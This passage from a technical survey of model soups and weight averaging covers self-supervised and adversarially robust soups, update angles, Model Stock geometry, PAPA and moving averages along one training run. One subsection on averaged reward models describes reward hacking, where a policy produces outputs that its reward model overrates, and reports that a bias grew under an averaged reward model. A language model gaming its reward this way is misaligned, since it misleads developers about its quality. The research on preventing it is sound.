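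For larger soups, they fine-tuned each copy with four learning rates, giving 16 members. They compared these soups with two baselines:

- an ordinary soup, which skips the self-supervised stage and so takes less training.
- a soup whose members all come from one self-supervised run. To choose that run, the researchers search over the same number of self-supervised and fine-tuning runs as the full method needs, so total training is equal.

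The table shows accuracy with uniform averaging on two sets of artificially corrupted images. In the last two rows, the self-supervised stage used unlabelled images with the same corruptions as the test set, but not the test images themselves. Fine-tuning still used ordinary labelled ImageNet images.

| Soup | Images for self-supervised stage | ImageNet-C (%) | LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 30.91 | 22.05 |
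| From one self-supervised run | ImageNet | 31.44 | 21.50 |
| From four self-supervised runs | ImageNet | 32.34 | 22.92 |
| From one self-supervised run | corrupted | 35.09 | 27.43 |
| From four self-supervised runs | corrupted | 35.72 | 29.48 |

The largest improvement came from training on unlabelled images from the shifted distribution. Combining several self-supervised runs added 0.6 points on ImageNet-C and 2.1 on LAION-C over the equal-compute baseline. These gains can't be attributed to diversity alone, because the baseline averages fewer networks. On ordinary ImageNet test images, every self-supervised soup scored within 0.3 points of the ordinary soup.

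A change that took less compute had a similar effect. Doubling the number of members by adding runs with a second way of distorting the training images raised the ordinary soup's scores to 32.95 percent on ImageNet-C and 24.69 percent on LAION-C. Both scores are higher than those of the 16-member soup from four self-supervised runs on ImageNet. Part of the increase came from the distortion itself, since an ordinary soup that used only the second kind scored 32.18 and 27.55 percent. Self-supervised training raised the doubled pool's scores further, to 33.68 and 25.22 percent.

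*Self-Soupervision* also compares its self-supervised soup directly with Ratatouille. Both soups had 16 members from four different starting points, but Ratatouille used four labelled datasets for the first stage. The self-supervised soup scored 79.09 percent on ImageNet and 22.92 percent on LAION-C, while Ratatouille scored 79.05 and 22.89 percent. Labels for the auxiliary data therefore added nothing measurable in this case.

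Gains on other tasks were small. Across 21 image datasets, greedy self-supervised soups averaged 67.5 percent accuracy on clean images, against 66.2 percent for the next best kind of soup. With corrupted images included, uniform self-supervised soups averaged 35.1 percent, against 34.6 percent. They were less accurate than ordinary soups on noisy images.

The team also mixed self-supervised networks without fine-tuning them. They chose the coefficients without labels, using gradient descent to concentrate each image's similarity on a few of its nearest neighbours. With 100 labelled CIFAR-10 images, a nearest-neighbour classifier using the mixed network's features reached 69.3 percent accuracy, compared with 56.2 percent for fine-tuning and 20.4 percent for a uniform average of the same members. However, one member received at least 71 percent of the weight on all 21 datasets, so the procedure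 worked more like selecting a suitable network than averaging diverse ones.

### Networks hardened against different attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network misclassify it. Researchers describe types of attack by the limit on the change δ. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of all the changes, and an ℓ2 limit caps their Euclidean length. Adversarial training hardens a network against one type by training it on the worst perturbation within the limit:

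minimise over θ: Σ max over allowed δ of ℓ(f(x + δ, θ), y)

Hardening a network against one type of attack leaves it vulnerable to others. In 2023, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues tried to combine several types of robustness by averaging weights, in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*. They hardened one network against ℓ∞ attacks, then briefly fine-tuned copies against ℓ2 attacks, against ℓ1 attacks, or on unaltered images. On ImageNet, fine-tuning against the other attacks took between a third of a pass and three passes over the data. The copies must all start from the same robust network, because such short fine-tuning works poorly from an ordinary one.

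Changing the soup's proportions gradually traded one kind of robustness for another. On CIFAR-10, some soups of networks trained to resist similar attacks were more robust than the specialist networks, even against the attacks those specialists were trained on. But when an image counted as correct only if the network resisted all three types of attack, the best soup scored 42.0 percent, while a network trained on all three scored 47.2 percent. The training procedures differed, so these scores do not show what each approach would achieve with equal compute. The soup's advantage is that a user can change the balance without more training, while joint training needs a new run for each balance.

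Croce and colleagues also tested soups under natural shifts. They combined four networks (the ℓ∞-hardened one and three fine-tuned from it) using 460 sets of coefficients, some negative. They chose the best combination for each test set using about 1,000 labelled images from that set, and also chose the one with the best average over all eight test sets. "Conflicting cues" are images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

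| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | Conflicting cues (%) | Average of eight test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.64 | 47.94 | 34.43 | 30.47 | 55.84 |
| ℓ∞-hardened member alone | 76.88 | 55.76 | 40.11 | 59.45 | 56.09 |
| Output ensemble of the four members | 81.31 | 54.82 | 39.51 | 56.02 | 60.02 |
| One soup for all test sets | 82.49 | 53.84 | 39.84 | 38.52 | 59.46 |
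| A separate soup for each test set | 82.29 | 56.39 | 40.73 | 67.03 | 64.24 |

The single soup kept almost all of the ordinary network's ImageNet accuracy and gained 3.6 points on average. It scored slightly below the ensemble of its members and below AdvProp, a method that trains one network on clean and attacked images together, which averaged 60.14 percent. The separate soups did much better, but each requires knowing the shift in advance and having labelled images from it. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the ℓ∞-hardened member alone had most of their advantage over ordinary training, and averaging added about 0.6 points on each.

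Mixing had a clearer benefit on images with conflicting cues, where the separate soup beat the hardened member by 7.6 points. All the best combinations for these images gave the ordinarily fine-tuned member a coefficient of −0.4. Croce and colleagues suggest that moving away from this member reduced the soup's reliance on texture. In tests on held-out images from four of the datasets, about 100 labelled examples were enough to find a good combination.

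### Averaged reward models

Distribution shift can also arise when a language model is trained. Developers fine-tune a network, called a reward model, on human comparisons to score outputs by how likely people are to prefer them. They then train the language model, called the policy, to earn high scores. As the policy changes, its outputs become less like those in the comparison data. It may then produce outputs that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking.

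*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models that agree on familiar outputs often disagree after this drift. Combining the outputs of several reward models was therefore more robust than using a single one. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked particularly well, but even they did not eliminate reward hacking.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging the weights of reward models instead of ensembling their outputs. The method fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different training settings, and uses the averaged model to score the policy. It aims to reduce errors from both policy drift and inconsistent human preferences. Each member needs its own fine-tuning run, so a comparison with a single reward model does not control for the amount of training. As is usual with weight averaging, the averaged model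 takes less compute to run than an output ensemble, and the difference is considerable when policy training involves scoring many outputs.

The saving restricts the kinds of diversity available, because *WARM* needs members with shared pretraining. It therefore cannot normally use the separately pretrained members that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*. In passages quoted by Montti in Search Engine Journal, the *WARM* researchers reported that the method was effective for summarization but acknowledged that it does not remove all biases in the preference data.

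Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the members have learned. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias in the policy's outputs grew during training with an averaged reward model, and it grew faster than with two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking. All three reward models scored biased outputs higher than unbiased ones.

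## Can members be too different from one another?

Differences between members help a soup only if the members' weights still average well. Several studies have looked for the right amount of difference by measuring the angle between members' fine-tuning updates. Two found larger gains for pairs whose updates pointed in less similar directions, while a study of 2,415 pairs found the best results where the updates were well aligned. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies chose members, merged them and scored the result.

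If τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ and τ₂ = θ₂ − θ₀ are the updates of two members, the angle φ between them satisfies

cos φ = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

A cosine of 1 means both runs moved the weights in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are perpendicular. Two random directions among millions of weights are almost exactly perpendicular, so even a small positive cosine shows that the runs have something in common.

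### Larger gains at wider angles

Wortsman and colleagues compared pairs of CLIP networks that differed in random seed, learning rate or image distortions. For each pair, they computed

gain = Acc(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½ · [Acc(θ₁) + Acc(θ₂)]

where Acc is the average accuracy over ImageNet and its five variants. The gain rose with the angle, and changing the training settings produced wider angles. The comparison included only learning rates below 10⁻⁴. Averaging often fails at higher rates, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely.

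Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their language-model branches. Less aligned pairs tended to gain more from averaging, with a correlation of −0.80 between alignment and gain, or −0.94 using only ranks. They measured alignment by comparing the main direction of each branch's averaged checkpoints, not whole updates. All pairs were positively but weakly aligned.

Huang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005 for the correlation, which overstates the evidence because each branch appears in four of the ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent. They included a branch only if its training loss stayed within 1 percent of the baseline's, and they warn that changing the training recipe too aggressively makes the merged model worse than its members.

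### Better merges at narrow angles

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged every pair of the 70 released CLIP networks using Model Stock, which moves the average of two networks back towards the pretrained weights. They compared each merged network with the better member of its pair. Many merged networks did worse on both ImageNet and the variants. Only some pairs, which they describe as well aligned, produced a network that did better on both.

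The evidence for that description is limited, because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show the cosines for only one randomly chosen pair that merged well and one that merged badly. They do not report a correlation across all 2,415 pairs.

They then tested alignment as a rule for choosing members, in a method called Similarity-Filtered Greedy Soup:

1. Start with the network that has the highest ImageNet accuracy.
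2. For each candidate, compute the cosine between its update and the update of every member already in the soup, layer by layer, and average the results.
3. Add the candidate if this average is at least a threshold δ.

The filtered soup performed about as well as an ordinary greedy soup, so alignment can replace validation accuracy as a way to keep out harmful members. Because the threshold treats all candidates above it alike, the result does not show that the most closely aligned members make the best soup. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call the method data-free, although finding the first network requires labelled data and someone has to choose δ.

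Some pairs failed completely. The table shows five of the worst, with the accuracy of each member and of the merged network.

| Members' ImageNet accuracy (%) | Merged (%) | Members' accuracy on the variants (%) | Merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.2 and 76.5 | 13.2 | 37.1 and 36.7 | 6.0 |
| 78.7 and 80.3 | 30.4 | 41.5 and 47.9 | 12.7 |
| 79.2 and 76.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 and 43.5 | 22.4 |
| 77.2 and 78.4 | 72.5 | 47.4 and 48.4 | 42.5 |
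| 77.3 and 77.3 | 75.5 | 44.2 and 47.2 | 46.8 |

Two members can be too different to merge well even when both are accurate, so their individual accuracies do little to predict whether merging will fail. One network in the second row scores 80.3 percent on ImageNet, close to the best in the collection, yet the merged network scores 30.4 percent.

### The mean of the pair or the better member

The three studies differ in almost every part of their design.

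| Study | Members | Merging rule | Merged model compared with | Pairs that did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | CLIP networks with learning rates below 10⁻⁴ | Equal average | Mean of the pair | Wide angle |
| Huang and colleagues | Five language-model branches with similar training loss | Average | Mean of the pair | Weak alignment |
| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | All 70 released CLIP networks | Model Stock | Better member on each measure | Strong alignment |

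The choice of comparison matters because members that lie further apart gain more over their mean almost automatically. If the loss is a bowl with curvature matrix H, then

½ · [L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] − L(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) = ⅛ · (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ H (θ₁ − θ₂)

The right side depends only on the difference between the members and on the curvature, so the gain grows with distance wherever the bottom of the bowl is. For updates of equal length, a wider angle means a greater distance. This example uses a single weight w and the loss w²:

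| Weights of the two members | Their losses | Loss of the soup | Gain over the mean | Gain over the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and −2 | 4 and 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 0 | 16 and 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The pairs in the last two rows are equally far apart, and their soups improve on the members' mean by the same amount. But the last soup is worse than its better member, which was already at the bottom of the bowl. Practitioners want to know whether the soup beats the network they would otherwise have used, and a gain over the mean shows only that averaging removed some error.

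The same problem appears in real results. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues list Model Stock scores for all six pairs of four networks: the best and worst on ImageNet (A and C) and the best and worst on the variants (B and D). The gains below, in percentage points, are calculated from those scores.

| Pair | ImageNet, over the mean | ImageNet, over the better | Variants, over the mean | Variants, over the better |
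|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| A and C | +0.6 | −2.1 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| A and D | 0.0 | −2.0 | +7.1 | +1.4 |
| B and C | +0.9 | −0.6 | +6.4 | +0.4 |
| B and D | −0.6 | −1.4 | +4.7 | −2.3 |
| C and D | +2.3 | +1.6 | +10.1 | +9.2 |

Four of the six pairs improved on both measures relative to the mean of their two members, but only one pair improved on both relative to the better member. The second comparison can be stricter than the choice a practitioner faces, because the better member may be a different network on ImageNet than on the variants. For A and B, this comparison uses the ImageNet score of one network and the robustness of the other.

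### Weak members and the merging rule

Wortsman et al. and Huang et al. both excluded runs that were likely to average badly, while Abdollahpoorrostam et al. used every run in their sweep. They drew learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so about a quarter of the runs should have a rate above 3 × 10⁻⁵, the highest in the standard CLIP grid, and nearly half of all pairs should include at least one of those runs.

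In that collection, wide angles may often result from high learning rates. Large steps move the weights further and probably add more random movement, which makes two updates less alike. Poor alignment would then correlate with poor merging even if wide angles did no harm among runs with moderate settings.

Model Stock's merging rule also leaves a poorly aligned pair close to the pretrained network. In each layer, it keeps the fraction 2cos φ/(1 + cos φ) of the average update and replaces the rest with pretrained weights. It keeps two thirds at a cosine of 0.5 but only 18 percent at a cosine of 0.1. The pretrained network scored 75.4 percent on ImageNet and 46.2 percent on the variants. Nearly all the fine-tuned networks beat that ImageNet score, so the merged network would tend to score below the better member even if an equal average of the same pair would have worked well.

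This also explains much of the apparent success of pairing C with D. The merged network scored 47.8 percent on the variants, nine points above either member but less than two points above the starting network.

Moving towards the starting network cannot by itself explain the complete failures, because the worst merged networks scored far below both their members and the starting network. The weights of those pairs may not average well. The rule could also contribute, since a negative cosine in a layer gives a negative fraction, which pushes that layer past the pretrained weights.

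The findings are therefore compatible. Among runs with moderate settings and similar quality, wider angles go with larger gains over the members. In an unscreened collection, wider angles are also a sign of runs that should not be in a soup. None of the three studies tested this directly by averaging the 2,415 pairs equally, separating them by learning rate, and plotting both kinds of gain against the angle.

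### The thin shell

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, studied the simplest case, where runs differ only in their random seed. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times with the same settings and compared the updates layer by layer. Within each layer, all the updates had nearly the same length l, and every pair formed nearly the same angle φ:

τᵢ · τⱼ = l² if i = j, and l² cos φ otherwise

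The rest of the geometry follows from this pattern. Let μ be the centre, the average of infinitely many such updates.

- The squared length of μ is l² cos φ. The cosine is therefore the share of an update's squared length that all the runs have in common.
- Every run lies at the same distance from the centre, r = l · √(1 − cos φ), so the runs form a thin shell around it.
- The deviations of any two runs from the centre are perpendicular, since (τᵢ − μ) · (τⱼ − μ) = l² cos φ − 2l² cos φ + l² cos φ = 0.
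- The average of N runs lies at distance r/√N from the centre.

Jang and colleagues suggest that the runs behave like draws from a Gaussian distribution. In a high-dimensional space, independent random noise around a point produces this kind of shell because the many small deviations add up to almost the same total each time. On this view, each run is a shared update plus noise from its seed, and averaging removes the noise.

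They used the average of all 50 networks as an estimate of the centre and measured how far other averages lay from it.

| Networks averaged | Distance from the centre | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

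The distances fall slightly faster than 1/√N, as expected if the estimated centre includes the networks under test. The distance should then be proportional to √(1/N − 1/50), which gives 9.19, 7.43 and 5.63 for two, three and five networks, almost exactly matching the measurements.

Accuracy rose with every step towards the centre, but most of the gain came from averaging the first few networks. Averaging two networks gave 60 percent of the gain from averaging 50 on ImageNet and 56 percent on the variants. Averaging five gave about 87 percent on both. This is roughly what would be expected if the loss is bowl-shaped, since averaging two runs halves the squared distance from the centre.

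Jang and colleagues also created networks without further training by adding random noise to the central weights. They scaled the noise in each layer to match the spread of the real runs. These networks were about as accurate on ImageNet as fine-tuned or averaged networks, and those closer to the centre were more accurate. The result suggests that distance from the centre matters more than which runs go into the average.

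The geometry also explains why a wide angle between members can be good or bad. When two runs with the same settings have a low cosine, more of their movement is noise. Averaging then removes more noise, so the gain over the members is larger, but that noise may also have made the members themselves worse.

### Do varied settings add anything?

If closeness to the centre matters most, a soup of runs with different settings may work mainly because it cancels noise. Jang and colleagues tested this with pairs of settings from a greedy soup. Averaging one network from each setting improved ImageNet accuracy. They then trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting and averaged each group to approximate its centre. Averaging the two centres brought no further improvement. They conclude that closeness to the centre may matter more than varied settings.

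That test covers only ImageNet accuracy, and theory predicts that diversity helps most under distribution shift. Their other results suggest that varied settings matter there. The table compares the 50 networks that differ only in seed with 48 networks from a sweep over learning rates and image distortions. All of these networks began with the final layer built from CLIP's captions.

| Soup | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the variants (%) |
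|---|---|---|
| 50 networks with the same settings | 80.59 | 48.85 |
| Uniform soup from 48 varied runs | 79.76 | 52.08 |
| Greedy soup from 48 varied runs | 80.42 | 50.83 |

The same-settings soup was the most accurate on ImageNet, but the uniform soup of varied runs was 3.2 points better on the variants. Diversity may explain that advantage, but the runs also differed in other ways. The same-settings runs trained for 16 passes with strong distortions, while the varied runs trained for ten passes with a mixture. Some of the varied runs also used low learning rates, which keep the weights closer to the pretrained network and may make those members more robust even before averaging. Isolating the effect of diversity would require comparing the average of several centres with each centre on the variants, but Jang and colleagues report that comparison only for ImageNet.

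### Choosing members for their diversity

The angle studies look at pairs, but a practitioner usually has to choose several members from a larger collection. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling*, compared ways of doing so on Office-Home. They hid each of the four domains in turn and ran ten trials per domain, each with 40 fine-tuned networks. Every method started from the network with the highest validation accuracy on the training domains:

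- The ordinary greedy method tries the remaining networks once, from most to least accurate.
- The "greedier" method tries every remaining network at each step, adds the one that gives the most accurate soup, and stops when none improves it.
- The "ranked" method sorts the remaining networks by their distance from the current soup, starting with the most distant, and adds the first that improves validation accuracy. It then sorts the rest again.

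Rojas and Alvarez-Melis tested two measures of distance for the ranked method: the ratio of unshared to shared errors that Ramé and colleagues had used, and the ordinary distance between the weights.

The greedier method gained accuracy fastest and typically stopped within ten steps. In its first four steps, it tended to choose more diverse networks than random selection would, even though it selects only for accuracy. Its early choices also tended to be far from the soup in weight space, and this pattern was even clearer. In its first several steps, the ordinary greedy method chose less diverse networks than random selection would, probably because the most accurate networks make similar mistakes.

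Both ranked versions, which choose the most distant network first, fell behind the greedier method in the early steps and then partly recovered. They finished below it on the validation images. On the hidden domains, their final accuracy was not clearly different from the greedier method's, while the ordinary greedy method finished significantly lower. The ranked soups had the most diverse members, so greater diversity alone did not produce the best soup.

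The benefit of diversity also ended after about five additions, when the greedier method no longer favoured diverse networks. By then the soup was closer to the middle of the collection, and each new member made up a smaller part of the average.

The ranked method accepted the first distant network that helped at all, even if another would have helped more. Incompatible weights cannot explain why it lagged, because it rejected any network that lowered validation accuracy. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis use the greedier method as a benchmark because they regard it as optimal, but with 40 networks it can take up to 820 validation tests, including the initial sorting, compared with 79 for the ordinary greedy method.

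### Holding members together during training

Selection can only work with networks that already exist. Another approach controls the distance between members while they train. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023), in *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, train several networks in parallel, each with its own data order, image distortions and regularisation. After every ten training steps, PAPA moves each network slightly towards the average of them all:

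θⱼ ← α · θⱼ + (1 − α) · θ̄

Training from random weights uses α = 0.99, so each move removes 1 percent of a network's distance from the average. If nothing else changed the weights, 69 moves, or 690 training steps, would halve the distance. Fine-tuning uses α = 0.9995, so halving the distance would take almost 14,000 steps. Fine-tuned networks need a weaker pull because they start from the same weights.

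The pull also has to weaken during training. Learning rates usually fall, so the steps that drive the networks apart become smaller, and a constant pull would make the networks too similar to benefit from averaging. PAPA therefore reduces 1 − α in proportion to the learning rate.

At the end, the user averages the networks into one. Uniform and greedy averages work about equally well here, but the greedy average is much better for independently trained networks. Compared with independent training, PAPA raised the networks' mean accuracy by up to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on ImageNet. These networks were trained from random weights, so their averages are not model soups in the strict sense. The gains show that networks can benefit from their differences if they are kept close enough together.

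Frequent averaging can be slow when the networks run on separate processors, because they must keep exchanging all their weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues therefore tested two variants that average only once every few passes over the data. One replaces every network with the average of all the networks, and the other replaces each with the average of a random pair. Both improved accuracy, but moving each network slightly toward the average at frequent intervals tended to work best.

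*WASH* (2024) reduces communication by shuffling weights between networks instead of averaging them. During training, it picks a small share of the weight positions at random and exchanges the values at those positions between the networks. This changes neither the average of the networks nor their total spread around it, because each position keeps the same set of values. But each network gradually receives values from all the others, which makes it harder for any of them to drift into a separate region of low loss.

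### What to measure before averaging

A practitioner with a finished sweep can check several things before averaging any weights:

- **Accuracy and training loss of each run.** These identify members that are weak on their own. Huang and colleagues' 1 percent limit on training loss is one example of a cut-off, but it applies to branches of one language model.
- **Length of each update.** This requires only the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Runs with the same settings should have nearly equal lengths in each layer, so an unusually long update may point to an excessive learning rate.
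- **Angle between updates.** This also needs no data. Wortsman and colleagues left out the scaling weights of normalisation layers, which can make updates look more alike than they are. Two runs that differ only in seed provide a useful reference, because they show how much of the angle is ordinary noise.
- **Overlap of errors.** The ratio of unshared to shared errors measures prediction diversity directly, but it takes labelled images and one pass through each network.

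No published threshold for the angle applies across models. A wide angle between two accurate runs with moderate learning rates is a reason to try averaging them, but it is a warning when combined with a very long update. The validation accuracy of the average is the final check. Testing every pair of 70 networks would take 2,415 passes over the validation set, so the weight measurements are most useful for deciding which combinations to try first.

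## How much can be gained by averaging along a single training run?

A soup needs several fine-tuning runs, but a single run also produces thousands of slightly different networks that can be averaged. This takes little extra compute, since the training program can update a running average after each step and store just one more copy of the weights. On DomainBed, the best average from a single run gained 1.5 points over the best ordinary network, compared with 2.0 points for a soup of 20 runs. Language model developers now often average the checkpoints of one run. For these models, the gain is largest while the learning rate is high, and most of it can disappear once the rate has fallen.

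### Four ways to average one run

An exponential moving average gives the most recent weights the most influence. After step t it is

θ̄ₜ = α · θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · θₜ

where θₜ is the network in training and the decay rate α is slightly below 1. The network from j steps ago therefore has a share of (1 − α)αʲ in the average. With α = 0.9, the newest network contributes 10 percent, the one before it 9 percent and the one before that 8.1 percent. Practitioners usually set α much closer to 1. The developers of *FSM-Net* (2026), a network that sharpens blurred photographs, use 0.999. Small changes in α make a large difference to how far back the average reaches:

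| Decay rate α | Steps until a network's share halves | Share from the last 1,000 steps | Share still from the starting weights after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | over 99.9% | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 63% | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 10% | 61% |

With a decay rate of 0.9999, the average at the end of a 5,000-step fine-tuning run would still consist mostly of the pretrained weights. A decay rate of 0.99 would limit the average to roughly the last few hundred steps.

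Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), the 2018 method of Izmailov and colleagues, takes fewer samples and spaces them widely. The practitioner trains the network for K₀ passes over the data, then continues with a learning rate that stays high or repeatedly rises and falls. The result is the equal average of n networks, saved K passes apart:

θ_SWA = (1/n) · [θ(K₀) + θ(K₀ + K) + θ(K₀ + 2K) + …]

The high learning rate moves the network between different low-loss points, so the sampled weights differ more than they would at the end of an ordinary run. According to Cha and colleagues, usually fewer than ten samples are averaged. They found the method poorly suited to DomainBed because a standard run on DomainNet makes fewer than two passes over the data, which leaves almost no samples to average.

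Their own method, SWAD, averages the weights after every step between a start t_s and an end t_e:

θ_SWAD = (1/(t_e − t_s + 1)) · [θ(t_s) + θ(t_s + 1) + … + θ(t_e)]

SWAD uses the validation loss to choose this window. The window opens at the first step whose loss is not beaten in the next N_s steps, and it closes when the loss starts to stay above r times its opening value for N_e steps. The closing rule matters for small datasets such as PACS, which has about 10,000 images, because a network can start to overfit within a few passes and the later weights would make the average worse. These rules add three settings (N_s, N_e and r), and SWAD needs two to six times as many validation tests as an ordinary DomainBed run.

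Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, dropped the search for a window. Their simple moving average starts at a step t₀ soon after fine-tuning begins and counts every later step equally:

θ̂ₜ = [(t − t₀)/(t − t₀ + 1)] · θ̂ₜ₋₁ + [1/(t − t₀ + 1)] · θₜ

In an equal-weight average, the newest network's share shrinks as the run goes on, whereas in an exponential average it stays at 1 − α. If equal-weight averaging starts at step 100, each network has a share of about 0.02 percent by step 5,000, and the networks are about 2,450 steps old on average. An exponential average would need a decay rate α of about 0.9996 to match that age. Arpit and colleagues found that starting early improved accuracy on hidden domains if the network was pretrained. They also found that averaging less often than every step made little difference unless the gaps were very long.

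SWAD and the simple moving average scored about the same on DomainBed. With a ResNet-50, they averaged 66.9 and 66.5 percent, respectively, over the five real datasets. Ordinary training scored 63.3 percent in the comparison with SWAD and 64.0 percent in the comparison with the moving average. SWAD's choice of window therefore added little over averaging almost the whole run.

### Validation accuracy becomes a better guide

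SWAD sets its averaging window using the validation loss of the network being trained. For their simple moving average, Arpit and colleagues instead validate the average itself and keep the version that scores best. They argue that this lets them do without a window, because the unaveraged network's accuracy on a hidden domain swings widely during a run even while its validation accuracy barely moves.

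They measured the effect on Terra Incognita, whose domains are camera locations. With one location hidden, they recorded validation accuracy and accuracy on the hidden location at regular intervals during training, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two. A value of 1 means both measures rank the checkpoints identically, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. They did the same for output ensembles of six networks from separate runs.

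| Hidden location | One network | Its moving average | Ensemble of six networks | Ensemble of six moving averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

For single networks, averaging raised the correlation at all four locations, though the standard errors reach 0.18. For ensembles, it raised the correlation at three of the four. Combining six unaveraged networks did not solve the problem by itself, since three of those correlations stayed below 0.5. Results on the other DomainBed datasets were mostly similar.

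Part of the increase may come from a shared trend. A moving average tends to improve steadily during a run on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and two rising curves have a high rank correlation even if their small fluctuations are unrelated. A practitioner who stops at the best validation score is still less likely to have stopped at a bad moment for the hidden domain.

Averaging along a run does not help in choosing between runs. Arpit and colleagues found that validation accuracy was still a poor guide to which of several independently trained networks would do best on the hidden domain. A uniform soup avoids that choice by averaging the weights of all the networks.

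### One run against many

Ramé and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging on DomainBed with the same training code, once with a random final layer and once with a final layer they had first trained alone on the frozen pretrained network. Their moving average followed the recipe of Arpit and colleagues, starting at step 100. The scores are averages over the five real datasets.

| Method | Runs trained | Passes per input | Random final layer (%) | Trained final layer (%) |
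|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 20 | 1 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Best moving average | 20 | 1 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Output ensemble | 20 | 20 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Greedy soup | 20 | 1 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Uniform soup | 20 | 1 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Uniform soup | 60 | 1 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

With a trained final layer, the moving average achieved three quarters of the 20-run soup's gain over the best single network. With a random final layer, it achieved about nine tenths. The final layer matters for a fair comparison, because setting the 60-run soup's 68.0 percent against the moving average's 66.6 percent would overstate the advantage of many runs by half.

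The remaining advantage of the 20-run soup came from three datasets. With a trained final layer, it beat the moving average by 0.9 points on PACS, 0.8 on DomainNet and 0.6 on Office-Home. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, the two were within 0.1 points of each other.

For the moving-average row, however, Ramé and colleagues trained 20 runs, kept a moving average for each, and reported the one with the highest validation accuracy. The table therefore compares two uses of a finished sweep and does not show what one run can do. A single run with sensible settings might score nearly as well, since validation accuracy poorly predicts which run is most robust, but the selection would also have removed runs with bad settings. None of these rows measures the difference between a single run and the selected one.

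The gain from a moving average also varied more with the training objective than the gain from a soup did. On the "Art" domain of Office-Home, a moving average added 2.1 points to ordinary training, 3.1 to Interdomain Mixup and nothing to CORAL, while soups of 20 models added at least 3.3 points with each objective. The CORAL result may be particular to that domain, because Cha and colleagues combined SWAD with CORAL on all five datasets and reached 67.3 percent, compared with 64.6 for CORAL alone.

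### Ensembles of moving averages

Weight averaging along a run can be combined with ensembling across several runs. Arpit and colleagues trained six networks with different seeds, settings and data splits, kept a moving average of each network's weights, and combined the outputs of the six averaged networks. They call this an ensemble of averages. Each input takes six forward passes. The table shows the ensemble's DomainBed accuracy with three pretrained networks.

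| Pretrained network | Ordinary training (%) | Moving average (%) | Ensemble of six networks (%) | Ensemble of six moving averages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50, a billion Instagram images and ImageNet | 67.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF, 3.6 billion Instagram images | 70.6 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

With the ResNet-50, the ensemble of averages scored 68.0 percent, the same as the best 60-run soup, using a tenth of the runs but six times the computation per input. That soup started from a trained final layer. When Ramé and colleagues started from a random one, as they say Arpit's moving averages did, their 60-run soup scored 67.1 percent. Most of the ensemble's lead over the random-start soup came from Terra Incognita (52.3 against 49.0 percent) and DomainNet (47.4 against 46.3), where they say a few bad runs had damaged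 the uniform soup.

The moving average's gain over ordinary training grew as pretraining improved, from 2.5 points to 3.9 and then 5.0. The first two networks are about the same size, so the increase between them probably comes from the pretraining data. The third is also more than three times larger, so its size may have contributed. With both of the stronger networks, one moving average beat an output ensemble of six unaveraged networks. Using six moving averages instead of one added 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0 points, a modest gain for five more training runs and five more passes per input.

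Arpit and colleagues explain the results by treating a moving average as an approximate ensemble of the networks it contains. By the same expansion that links soups to ensembles, the gap between the two is roughly

½ · (1/T) · Σ (θₜ − θ̂)ᵀ ∇²f (θₜ − θ̂)

where T is the number of steps averaged and ∇²f is the curvature of a class score with respect to the weights. They calculated this quantity on images from a hidden domain and found values close to zero, while the class scores themselves varied widely. A moving average therefore behaves much like an ensemble of its own checkpoints. Those checkpoints share many mistakes, which leaves something for separate runs to correct.

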